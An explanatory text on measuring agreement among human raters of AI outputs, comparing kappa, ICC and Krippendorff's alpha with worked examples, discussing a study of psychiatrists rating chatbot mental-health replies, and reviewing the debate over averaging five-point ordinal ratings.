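Severity is a constant difference between raters. If one physician rates every answer a point lower than her colleague, the two rank the answers in the same order and disagree only about how good an answer must be to earn a 4.

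Raters with different standards value different things. One physician may mark down an answer that leaves out a side effect, while another marks down an answer that is too long for a worried patient to read. Each will be stricter than the other on some answers and more lenient on others.

Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, set out the usual statistical model, which treats a rating as a sum:

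rating = overall mean + quality of the output + severity of the rater + interaction + error.

The interaction is a rater's particular liking or dislike for one output, after allowing for the output's general quality and the rater's severity. Interactions come from differences in raters' standards, whereas errors come from slips such as misreading a dose. When every physician rates every answer only once, no calculation can separate the two, so Liljequist and colleagues add them together and call the sum "noise". The hospital could tell them apart by having each physician rate some answers again a few weeks later, without pointing out the repeats, because slips would change while standards would mostly stay the same.

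### One example, several coefficients

Suppose that two raters, A and C, rate the same four outputs.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Rater C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.25 |

C always rates two points lower than A, and both rate output 3 highest. They differ only in severity, but common measures of agreement give very different results for this pair.

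| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Agreement within one point | 0% |
| Weighted kappa (squared distances) | 0.09 |
| ICC(3,1), consistency | 1.00 |
| ICC(2,1), absolute agreement | 0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (interval) | −0.47 |

Percent agreement is the share of outputs to which two raters give the same rating. It is easy to understand but doesn't account for agreement by chance. In *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (Vossler, Feng and colleagues, 2026), six reviewers rated 18 possible reasons for patients' long hospital stays on a five-point scale. Pairs of reviewers gave the same rating 31.5% of the time and came within one point of each other 72.6% of the time. Two people choosing at random among all five points would match 20% of the time and come within one point 52% of the time. If they chose at random among only 2, 3 and 4,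 those figures would rise to 33% and 78%. Two raters with a strong central tendency bias could therefore agree more often than the reviewers on both measures, even if they hadn't read the outputs.

Kappa allows for luck by comparing the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement to expect by chance:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement).

Unweighted kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as disagreeing just as much as a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps as worse, usually by squaring the distance. In the example, A and C are two points apart on every output, so the observed disagreement is 2² = 4. The expected disagreement is the average squared distance between each of A's four ratings and each of C's four, whichever outputs they belong to. Over these 16 pairs it is 4.375, so weighted kappa is 1 − 4 ÷ 4.375, or about 0.09.

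The choice of weights matters when raters often differ by only one point. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a test of a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy, three people scored each answer's correctness from 0 to 2. They were unanimous on 56% of the answers and often split between 1 and 2 on the rest. Krippendorff's alpha for ordinal data was 0.69. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters that counts neighbouring scores as full disagreement, was lower.

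The intraclass correlation (ICC) splits the variance of the ratings into the parts of the statistical model. The mean ratings of the four outputs are 3, 3, 4 and 3, with a variance of 0.25. The two raters' means, 4.25 and 2.25, have a variance of 2. Nothing remains for noise, because each output's mean and each rater's severity predict every rating exactly. The consistency form of the coefficient, ICC(3,1), ignores severity:

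ICC(3,1) = variance between outputs ÷ (variance between outputs + noise) = 0.25 ÷ 0.25 = 1.00.

The absolute-agreement form, ICC(2,1), counts severity as disagreement:

ICC(2,1) = variance between outputs ÷ (variance between outputs + variance between raters + noise) = 0.25 ÷ 2.25 = 0.11.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form as kappa but calculates chance disagreement differently. It pools all eight ratings, regardless of who gave them, and takes the average squared distance between any two, which is 2.71. Some of these pairs are two ratings by the same person, which are close together and lower the average. The observed disagreement is still 4, so alpha is 1 − 4 ÷ 2.71, or −0.47. For kappa, every chance pair has one rating from A and one from C, so C's severity increases the expected disagreement along with the observed disagreement, and kappa stays near zero. Kappa can therefore be higher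 when raters use the categories differently, which *Agreement between self-reported and general practitioner-reported chronic conditions among multimorbid patients* mentions as one of two paradoxes of kappa.

Alpha can be negative even when two raters put the outputs in exactly the same order, as A and C do. When the outputs differ little, a constant gap in severity between raters is enough to make it negative. People often describe a negative alpha as agreement worse than chance, which can wrongly suggest that one rater liked whatever the other disliked.

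Whether a gap in severity matters depends on how the hospital will use the ratings. If both physicians rate both chatbots, C's severity lowers the two means equally, so the comparison is fair. If the hospital will approve a chatbot only when its mean is at least 4, A would approve it and C would not. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same distinction, noting that consistency is enough for ranking faces but that choosing those above a fixed score requires absolute agreement. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both forms of the ICC whenever raters differ in level. A large difference between the two, such as 1.00 and 0.11, shows that severity is the problem, and a statistical model can then adjust for it.

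### When most outputs get the same rating

Agreement coefficients depend on the outputs as well as the raters. Suppose two physicians rate two sets of 20 answers and match on 18 in each. They agree on nine 4s and nine 5s in the first set, and on eighteen 5s in the second. In both sets, each physician gives a 4 to one answer that the other rates 5.

| | Both give 4 | Both give 5 | They differ | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
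|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied answers | 9 | 9 | 2 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Uniform answers | 0 | 18 | 2 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

Each physician gives the uniform answers a 5 so often that about 18 of their ratings would match even if they rated different texts. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* works through similar cases, including one with high agreement and a negative kappa, and shows that an alternative coefficient, AC1, stays close to the observed agreement.

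The ICC behaves in the same way. If severity and noise together have a variance of 0.25 and the outputs have a variance of 1, ICC(2,1) is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.80. If the hospital drops its weaker chatbot and the remaining answers have a variance of 0.0625, the ICC falls to 0.20, although the physicians rate as carefully as before.

Some researchers respond to a low coefficient by using other measures. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered each of 336 multiple-choice questions about 24 papers on a virus that may cause breast cancer. At least two of the three gave the same answer to 310 questions (92%), but alpha was only 0.34. The researchers thought alpha was too sensitive to a single different answer when there were only three, so they designed their own measures.

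The 92% overstates the experts' agreement, because three people choosing at random among four options would produce at least one matching pair 62.5% of the time. The share of matching pairs is a stricter measure, and the published quartiles show it was between 64% and 81%. If the researchers calculated one alpha for all the questions, a value of 0.34 implies that between 46% and 71% of pairs would have matched by chance. One would expect chance matches to be this frequent if a few answers were much more common than the rest, as in the uniform set of chatbot answers.

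Researchers can't dismiss a low coefficient in such cases as a mathematical accident. The physicians who agreed on eighteen 5s gave the hospital good evidence that they like most of the answers, but no help in finding the weak ones, because each gave the 4 to a different answer. AC1 would be high for this set, and a reader could easily take that as proof that the physicians can recognise a weak answer. Both the percentage and the coefficient are worth reporting, along with how often raters chose each category.

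The same raters can also agree well on one quality and hardly at all on another. In *CLARA* (2026), trained raters scored ten group discussions on seven dimensions of collaboration. Alpha was 0.73 for conflict but −0.09 for compatibility. Averaging alpha over the seven dimensions would have hidden both extremes.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

The most detailed recent study of expert disagreement about AI answers comes from mental health. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or heavy drinking. The messages varied in how serious the problem was and how directly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90, giving 360 responses.

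Three certified psychiatrists rated every response on eight factors, from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written it. The form described every point of every scale. First, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. After the rating, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes about how they had chosen their ratings.

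| Factor | ICC(2,1) | Alpha | Mean, rater A | Mean, rater B | Mean, rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
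| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of at least 0.75 is excellent. The ICCs for all eight factors were poor. The high means suggest that the responses were often good, so limited variation between responses probably lowered the ICCs, but it does not explain gaps of more than a point between the psychiatrists' means.

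The largest gap was on boundaries, which covers whether a response makes the limits of an AI clear and tells the user when to seek professional help. Rater A mostly gave 3, 4 or 5, while Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%), including 163 of the 170 that A rated 4. The negative alpha does not show that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, although Jafari and colleagues interpret it that way. In the earlier example, A and C never disagree about which output is better, yet their four ratings, which resemble the psychiatrists' ratings of boundaries, produce an even lower alpha.

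In the interviews, C reported giving a high rating only when a response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, which few responses did. For A, it was enough that a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A numerical gap that looks like a difference in severity can therefore come from different standards. If C requires a disclaimer that almost no response has, C's ratings will be low and nearly constant, just as they would be if C were simply strict.

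The harm ratings need careful reading because the paper describes their direction in two ways. Its appendix defines a severity score of 1 as likely death or irreversible harm and 5 as no foreseeable harm, and a likelihood score of 1 as near-certain and 5 as none. The methods section also gives 5 as the best score on every factor. But the results section treats high scores as signs of more harm. On that reading, psychiatrist C, whose means were 4.73 and 4.78, found the responses more dangerous and less adequate than the others did, which Jafari and colleagues cite as evidence of a coherent outlook.

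The psychiatrists had the full descriptions while they rated, so the appendix is the better guide. By that guide, C judged the responses less harmful than the other two raters did, but gave them the lowest marks for boundaries and empathy. These ratings are compatible, because a response can be cold and still be safe. They do show that C was not consistently severe. Adding a point to all of C's ratings would bring them closer to the others' on boundaries and push them further away on harm.

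The study gives good evidence that the psychiatrists differed systematically. Across all factors, A's rating was higher than C's in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%, an imbalance that random slips would not produce. The study cannot show how many slips there also were, because each psychiatrist rated each response only once. The interviews help explain the ratings of boundaries, where C's stated rule closely fits the ratings. They are weaker evidence for the other factors, since people can come up with a coherent philosophy afterwards for ratings they gave quickly.

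### How far averaging can help

The usual remedy for disagreement is to average the ratings. An average of *k* raters keeps all of the variance between outputs, *V*o, but divides the unwanted variance from severity and noise, *V*u, by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore

ICC(2,k) = *V*o ÷ (*V*o + *V*u ÷ *k*) = *k* · ICC ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) · ICC),

where ICC on the right is ICC(2,1), the value for one rater. The formula assumes that the raters judge independently and that any further raters resemble the present ones.

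*Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (Kawai, Sakashita and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that can be used to check the formula. Seven models explained 23 difficult cases to a newly qualified doctor. Five pathologists and three clinicians rated the explanations from 1 (does not work as an explanation) to 5 (usable without revision and free of medical errors). Among the pathologists, the highest ICC(2,1) for any model was 0.138. For the average of all five, the formula gives 5 × 0.138 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.138), or about 0.445, and the published figure is 0.444. The clinicians' highest values were 0.226 for one rater and 0.466 for the average of three, which also fit the formula.

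Kawai and colleagues calculated these coefficients separately for each model, so the variance between outputs comes only from differences among one model's 23 explanations, which may have been of similar quality. A coefficient calculated across all seven models could be higher if the pathologists agreed about which models were good. The five descriptions also combine medical errors with wording and structure, so a pathologist who cares about style and one who looks only for errors could reasonably give the same explanation different ratings.

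The formula also gives the number of raters needed for a chosen reliability. Over all factors together, the psychiatrists' ICC(2,1) was 0.269, so reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take nine such raters (0.768), since eight would fall just short (0.746). Even nine may be too few, because the pooled coefficient counts differences between factors as if they were differences between responses, and it is higher than the coefficients for six of the eight individual factors. For boundaries alone, with an ICC of 0.087, the hospital would need 32 psychiatrists to reach 0.75. These numbers are rough because the ICCs were estimated from only three raters.

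Many studies rely on the average of several ratings being more reliable than a single rating. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), trained people rated 60 interpretations of interview passages. The reliability of a single rater was 0.49–0.55 on the three criteria, but averaging three raters raised it to 0.74–0.78, and the study used this average as its standard for judging an AI rater. These figures use the consistency form of the ICC, which ignores differences in raters' severity. Three of the four raters judged each passage, and which three varied, so a severe rater would have lowered the averages of some passages and not others. The true reliability of the averages may therefore have been lower than reported.

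Averaging can recover information that is hard to see in single ratings. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-5.6 replied to distressed people on Reddit. It measured, among other things, endorsement, meaning agreement with the writer's own account of who or what was to blame. Members of the public hardly agreed with one another about endorsement (ICC(2,1) = 0.08). Yet their average, usually over three people, agreed with the average of two clinically trained raters at a weighted kappa of 0.41, about the same as the 0.40 between the two trained raters. This suggests that the untrained raters' judgements contained more than noise, although the study used responses chosen to vary widely in endorsement, which makes agreement easier to achieve, and the true value of the 0.40 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

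In the same study, both trained raters found endorsement in 30 cases, but a majority of the untrained raters noticed it in only 18. Averaging cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but it cannot correct an oversight that most raters share, and adding more such raters makes the wrong answer look more certain.

### A standard that no rater holds

Jafari and colleagues object to averaging for a different reason. If A and C have sensible but incompatible ideas of a good response, the average of their ratings reflects neither idea. For example, if A gives a response 4 on the boundaries scale and C gives it 2, the average is 3, which the form describes as a response with a partial disclaimer that is still a little too directive. Neither psychiatrist thinks this describes the response, and the response may not contain a disclaimer at all.

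Adding psychiatrists would not help here. With 32 raters the average would be precise, but it would depend on how many of them thought like A and how many like C. Two hospitals that recruited mostly from different clinics or traditions could get different averages, both with narrow margins of error. Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice because it sets how much weight each outlook receives without anyone having to defend the decision.

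Averages are still useful for many purposes, even when no rater would accept them as a standard. If one chatbot is better than another by both A's standard and C's, it will have the higher average, and the hospital can choose it without deciding who is right. This doesn't work when the standards favour different chatbots, as in this example.

| | Chatbot 1 | Chatbot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean from rater A | 4.5 | 3.5 |
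| Mean from rater C | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Average of both | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Raters A and C clearly prefer different chatbots, and the hospital has to decide which rater it agrees with about what its patients need. Averaging their ratings makes the chatbots look equivalent, so the hospital can see the disagreement only if it keeps the two sets of ratings separate.

Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their outlook before they rate anything, and that researchers publish the ratings separately for each outlook. They also suggest that a person review any response on which raters strongly disagree, though this would not catch a response if all three psychiatrists missed the same danger in it. The psychiatrists' ratings lay further from their average on responses about suicidal thoughts (0.60 points) than on those about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (0.46). The paper describes suicide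 and self-harm as the most disputed topics, but its figures show as much disagreement about hallucinations as about suicidal thoughts, and the differences between topics are small compared with those between the psychiatrists.

Another approach is to keep every rater's judgement as a possible standard. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) compares an AI rater's scores for student essays with each human rater's scores instead of a single correct score. Kawai and colleagues expect that tools for writing pathology reports may have to adapt to the preferences of individual doctors and institutions.

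These methods have a weakness, because when people disagree, an AI rater can easily agree with them as well as they agree with one another. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people had labelled texts. In the seven with the least agreement, alpha was only 0.28 among people, and between 0.29 and 0.44 between people and most of the AI models. A study that treats every human rating as equally valid also needs a way to recognise ratings that are simply mistakes.

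### What clearer instructions can change

Some disagreement that looks like a clash of values comes from a badly written question. In the study of cancer papers, experts could tick several reasons for each of their conclusions, and they sometimes chose opposite ones, such as "Appropriate methodology/tools" and "Inappropriate methodology/tools". The researchers concluded that the type of question had confused people and left those answers out of the analysis. Improving the form was a more obvious remedy than interviewing the experts about their choices.

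The scale for boundaries has a similar fault. A 2 means a response has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 means it states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. No level fits a response that has no disclaimer but stays within its role and sends the user to a doctor. C seems to have based the rating on the disclaimer and A on the recommendation of professional help, so both could say they had used the form correctly.

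The researchers could have split the item into three questions: whether the response says it comes from an AI, whether it gives a diagnosis or treatment plan, and whether it recommends professional help. A and C would probably have agreed on most of these, since they are largely matters of fact. They would still have disagreed about whether a response without a disclaimer is acceptable, but that disagreement would have been visible in the data and easy to describe.

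Jafari and colleagues doubt that more preparation would have helped. Their psychiatrists had already discussed the scales, and the researchers worry that longer discussions would have produced conformity rather than better judgement. They also doubt that there is a correct answer. As one psychiatrist put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." The worry about conformity is reasonable, but it applies to discussions among raters, not to rewriting an ambiguous item before they start. The psychiatrists also had only ninety minutes for eight scales, or about eleven minutes each.

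Other studies suggest that preparation has limits. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated conversations for skill in resolving conflicts and managing projects. After several rounds of calibration, kappa between two experts was still only 0.45 to 0.64. Vossler and colleagues gave increasingly detailed definitions of a cause of long hospital stays, but these did not match how clinicians made their ratings. After repeated discussions, the team realised that the clinicians were thinking about how smoothly a patient moved through each stage of care, not the total length of the stay. Even after the team changed the question to reflect this, pairs of reviewers gave the same rating less than a third of the time.

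Sometimes one rater causes most of the disagreement. In the study of student essays, human raters had extremely low agreement about the conclusions of essays on one topic. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* attributes this to a single rater, who may have needed better calibration. Before deciding that its experts hold irreconcilable views, the hospital could compare the ratings of each pair of physicians and ask the one who differs from the rest to explain a few of hers. If she has misunderstood the item, the hospital can correct the instructions and have her rate the answers again. If she understands it and still disagrees, her ratings belong in the results, identified as reflecting her own standard.

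## Whether five-point ratings can be averaged

Even if the hospital's physicians all share one standard, averaging their ratings treats the steps between categories as equal, and on a five-point item they may not be. Researchers have disagreed for nearly a century about whether this makes the mean worthless or only slightly inexact.

### An argument from relabelling

The case against averaging goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who in 1946 classified measurement scales by the information in their numbers. From his classification came the idea of "permissible statistics", which rules out means for ordinal data. Larroulet Philippi, in *Against Prohibition*, reconstructs the reasoning behind the ban. For agreement ratings, it goes as follows:

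1. The numbers 1 to 5 record only the order of the answers.
2. Any other numbers in the same order, such as 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, would record the answers equally well.
3. A conclusion follows from the ratings only if it holds for every such set of numbers. Otherwise two researchers could draw opposite conclusions from the same answers.
4. A change of numbers can reverse the order of two means.

The ratings alone therefore cannot establish that one system is better on average. The reversal can occur with just two systems and five ratings each.

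| | Ratings | Mean | Mean if 4 becomes 5 and 5 becomes 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| System B | 1, 1, 4, 4, 4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

The new numbers make the step from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree" twice as large as the others without changing any rater's answer, and nothing on the form rules out this spacing.

Stevens was less strict about averaging ordinal data than many later writers. Jamieson (2004), in *Likert Scales: How to (Ab)Use Them*, mentions a paper that lists analysing ordinal data by such methods as the first of "the seven deadly sins of statistical analysis". She also objects that ratings often pile up at one end of the scale or split between both ends, and that a mean describes neither pattern well, even if the steps between ratings are equal.

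### When no relabelling can change the order

If system A's ratings stochastically dominate system B's, A has the higher mean whatever numbers the five categories have, as long as higher categories get higher numbers. Stochastic dominance means that the share of A's ratings in a given category or a lower one is never larger than B's, and is smaller for at least one category. If each system has the smaller share for some category, which system has the higher mean depends on the numbers chosen.

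| Share of ratings at or below | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| System B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% | 100% |

A has the smaller share of ratings at or below 1 and at or below 2, but B has the smaller share at or below 3, so neither system dominates. If B's ratings had been 1, 1, 3, 3 and 3, its shares would have been 40%, 40% and 100%, and A would have had a higher mean under any numbering that kept the categories in order.

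Real data sometimes meet the condition. Larroulet Philippi cites the economist Richard Easterlin's 1974 comparison of happiness and income in the United States. In the highest income group, 4% of people were "not very happy", compared with 13% in the lowest. In the highest group, 41% were "fairly happy" or less, compared with 68% in the lowest. The highest income group therefore has the higher mean under any numbering that keeps the answers in order.

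Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, recommend checking for dominance before comparing any summary of two groups. They give the hypothetical example of asking 100 Marines and 100 college students how often they feel sad.

| | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Always | Mean (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines | 40 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 2.75 |
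| Students | 5 | 12 | 19 | 44 | 20 | 3.62 |

The students have the higher mean, but more of the Marines are always sad. To give the Marines the higher mean, a researcher would have to count "always" as 14 instead of 5, which hardly anyone would accept. Schnuerch and colleagues worry mainly that "students are sadder" describes these groups poorly under any numbering, because so many Marines are at one extreme or the other.

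Rank tests, which many textbooks recommend for ordinal data, have the same weakness. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test uses only the order of the ratings, so relabelling cannot affect it. For systems A and B, it compares each of A's ratings with each of B's. B wins 15 of the 25 comparisons, because each of its three 4s beats all five of A's 3s. B therefore does better on the test, although A has the higher mean. Neither result shows that two raters gave B the lowest possible rating.

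Schnuerch and colleagues found a split of this kind in a March 2020 poll, in which more than 11,000 Americans rated Donald Trump's and their state officials' responses to the pandemic. Trump received slightly more "excellent" ratings than the state officials (24% against 21%) and far more "poor" ratings (32% against 8%). A statistical model that allowed this pattern fitted the answers much better than one that required dominance, in which one side has at least as large a share of ratings at or above every point on the scale. The pattern disappeared within each party, since Republicans rated Trump above their state officials and Democrats rated him below.

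Such a test needs a lot of data. With a tenth of the poll (about 1,100 ratings of each), the evidence for crossing was only about 8 to 1. The method also assumes that different people rated the two things, but the hospital's physicians rate both chatbots. With five ratings of each, the hospital can see whether the order of its own two means depends on the numbering, but it cannot tell whether one chatbot would dominate among physicians in general.

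### How much a researcher has to know about the steps

Many comparisons fail the dominance condition, but Larroulet Philippi argues that researchers can often do without it. People usually know something about how far apart the answers are, even if they can't prove that the steps are equal. The argument from relabelling leaves out this knowledge by treating 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000 as no worse than 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

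For any two sets of ratings, one can work out which distances between points on the scale affect the comparison of their averages. System A has two 3s where B has 1s, and three 3s where B has 4s. A therefore has the higher average if twice the distance from 1 to 3 is more than three times the distance from 3 to 4. If all steps are equal, A leads by 4 steps to 3. B overtakes A once the step from 3 to 4 is more than a third larger than the average of the two steps below it. The hospital could hardly rule out a difference of that size, so A's lead should not count for much.

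Other leads are much safer. A system with ratings of 2, 4, 4, 5 and 5 has a mean of 4.0, and one with 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4 has a mean of 3.2. The first system does not dominate the second, because it has the only 2. But it would lose its lead only if the step from 2 to 3 were at least about five times as large as the steps above it.

Larroulet Philippi uses Bayesian statistics for the cases in between. Let *h* be the researcher's confidence, before seeing the ratings, that system A is better on average, and *k* her confidence that the distances are such that A's ratings really do put it ahead. After she sees the ratings, her confidence in A should be

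*hk* ÷ (*hk* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *k*)).

If *h* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.8, the result is 0.8. If *k* is 0.5, the ratings don't change her opinion. The formula covers only her doubts about distances. In a real study, she would also have doubts about the raters and the choice of outputs.

It would be inconsistent to reply, as a strict opponent of averaging might, that *k* is always 0.5 for an ordinal scale. A system C with ratings of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4 would beat B if the step from 3 to 4 is smaller than the distance from 1 to 3. A beats B only if that step is smaller than two thirds of the distance. Anyone who thinks the step might fall between these limits must be more confident that C beats B than that A does, and so cannot give both a *k* of 0.5.

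Larroulet Philippi's main example is the hardness scale that Friedrich Mohs devised in the 19th century, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which scratches which. Textbooks present it as the standard case of a purely ordinal scale, but Mohs also tested minerals with a file and chose the scale's ten minerals so that the gaps between them would not be too uneven. Later measurements showed that each step is about 60% larger than the one before, except the last, which is much larger.

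If each step on the scale were 60% larger than the one before, system B would move ahead of system A, but the system with the mean of 4.0 would not be affected. Whoever writes the labels for a five-point item can also try to space them evenly, as Mohs did with his minerals, although a label such as "agree" is harder to test than a mineral. In *On Measurement Scales*, Larroulet Philippi argues that dividing scales into ordinal and interval is too coarse, and many rating scales probably do lie between the two.

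### Robust tests and summed scales

Other defenders of averaging cite evidence that parametric tests are robust, meaning that they stay accurate even when the data don't have the shape the tests assume. These tests, such as the t-test, use means and SDs. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales* describes a review by Geoff Norman, a specialist in medical education research, who used real and simulated data to argue that parametric tests work well on ordinal ratings. *Resolving the 50-year debate around using and misusing Likert scales*, Carifio and Perla's reply to Jamieson and others, cites simulations of the F-test, which compares several means at once. The test went wrong only when the groups differed extremely in variance.

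Stevens's objection remains even when a test is robust. A robust test seldom gives a significant result when two sets of numbers differ only by chance, but whether a difference in the numbers is also a difference in quality depends on what the categories mean to the raters. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) also separates these two issues, and concludes that researchers may do better to examine the statistical assumptions of an analysis than to use only the methods Stevens allowed.

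Carifio and Perla's second argument concerns Likert scales in the strict sense. They compare scales to molecules, which have properties that single atoms lack. In their view, a sum of at least eight reasonably related items behaves like interval data even if each item is ordinal. They do not extend this to single items, which they think researchers should analyse only very rarely.

Researchers have used the argument for single items anyway. In *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data*, Novikova, Lemon and Rieser (2016) asked online workers to rate short descriptions of restaurants and similar venues for informativeness, naturalness and phrasing, with one six-point question for each. They justified averaging the answers by quoting Carifio and Perla, who had called it "perfectly appropriate" but were referring to summed scales. The hospital also measured accuracy with a single item, so the quotation doesn't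 justify averaging those ratings either.

Researchers still analyze ordinal data in different ways. In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) report that researchers largely agree that single items need methods that do not assume distances between ratings, but still disagree about summed scales. However, in their random sample of 94 papers with ordinal data from the main 2024 conference on human–computer interaction, 131 of the 257 tests that compared several conditions or factors depended on those distances. Of these, 71 were ordinary analyses of variance and 60 used the aligned rank transform, which many researchers consider safe for ordinal data although it subtracts averages before ranking.

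The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which the papers used 61 times, has a similar problem. It ranks the differences between paired ratings by size. If one physician rates the two chatbots 5 and 4 and another rates them 1 and 3, the test treats the second difference as larger, which assumes that two steps at the bottom of the scale are a bigger difference than one step at the top. A researcher who chooses a test because it is "non-parametric" may therefore still be assuming that the steps are equal.

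### False alarms, misses and inversions

The best-known recent criticism of averaging comes from psychology. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, looked up every article in three leading journals that mentioned "Likert". All the articles that analysed ordinal data treated the ratings as equally spaced. There were 68 of them, according to *Ordinal Models*, an introduction to alternatives to this approach.

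Liddell and Kruschke demonstrated three errors that can result from comparing mean ratings. In a false alarm, the means differ even though the raters' underlying judgements do not differ on average. In a miss, the underlying judgements differ on average but the means do not. In an inversion, the group with the lower underlying average has the higher mean rating. A graph in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* shows how all three arise from the average and spread of the underlying judgements.

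Suppose raters judge each answer on a continuous scale, their judgements follow a bell curve, and they report the nearest whole number from 1 to 5. A judgement of 6.3 becomes a 5, because that is the highest rating allowed.

| | Mean of hidden judgements | SD of hidden judgements | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.48 |
| System Q | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.97 |
| System R | 5.0 | 2.0 | 4.23 |
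| System S | 5.6 | 2.0 | 4.48 |

P and Q have the same hidden mean, but their mean ratings differ by half a point, which is a false alarm. The hidden means of P and S differ by more than a point, but their mean ratings are the same, which is a miss. R has a higher hidden mean than P but a lower mean rating, which is an inversion. Opinions about Q, R and S vary widely, and the scale cuts off the highest of them while recording most of the low ones in full.

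The steps between categories are equal in this example, so unequal spread alone can cause all three errors. In a tutorial summarising the argument, Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) consider unequal steps the most important cause and also mention ratings that bunch at the ends of the scale. If the spreads were the same and raters used the same cut-offs, the system with the higher hidden mean would always have the higher expected rating.

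These errors can occur even when one set of ratings dominates another. P has a smaller share of ratings than Q at or below 1, 2 and 3, and an equal share at or below 4. P therefore has a higher mean rating than Q under every numbering that keeps the five points in order, though their hidden means are equal. Renumbering gives all 5s the same new value, however far apart the judgements behind them were.

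Liddell and Kruschke also report that averaging several items does not reduce the errors, which contradicts Carifio and Perla. The example shows why. If each of eight items wrongly puts P ahead of R, their sum will too, because adding items doesn't restore what each one cuts off.

The frequency of these errors is less certain, because the survey of journals counted how many psychologists averaged ratings, not how many reached a false conclusion by doing so. Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordered probit models, which estimate the hidden mean and spread separately, but the hidden mean may be the wrong target. An answer that a physician would rate above "strongly agree" if she could may be no more useful to a patient than an ordinary 5, in which case the hospital has little reason to prefer R to P.

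### What rounding does to a mean

Averages can also mislead because texts of different value can get the same rating. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) assume the best case for averaging, in which a rater sees all the steps as equal. She values each text on a scale from 0 to 5 and rounds up, so anything above 2 and up to 3 becomes a 3. The worse of two systems can still get the higher average rating.

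Imagine that system X always produces text with a true quality of 2.95, while system Y's text is equally often 2.05 and 3.05.

| | True quality | Mean quality | Ratings | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | always 2.95 | 2.95 | always 3 | 3.0 |
| System Y | 2.05 or 3.05 | 2.55 | 3 or 4 | 3.5 |

X is better by 0.4, but its rating is lower by 0.5 because rounding adds 0.05 to each of X's texts and 0.95 to each of Y's. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that the worse system gets the higher rating whenever rounding favors it by more than the difference in true quality. Rounding up adds less than a full point, so this can happen only between systems less than a point apart, but many new systems improve on old ones by less than that.

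The result does not depend on rounding up. A rater who rounds to the nearest whole number would make the same mistake if every quality in the example were half a point higher. The check for relabelling would not reveal this mistake, because Y's ratings dominate X's.

Disagreement between raters reduces the error. If raters' readings of each text were spread evenly over half a point in either direction, some would give X's texts a 4 and some would give Y's weaker texts a 2. The expected mean ratings would be 3.45 for X and 3.05 for Y, which is the right order and the right difference. The risk of error is therefore greatest when raters agree almost perfectly and the systems' quality is very steady, but real raters seldom agree that closely. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales instead of five-point ratings.

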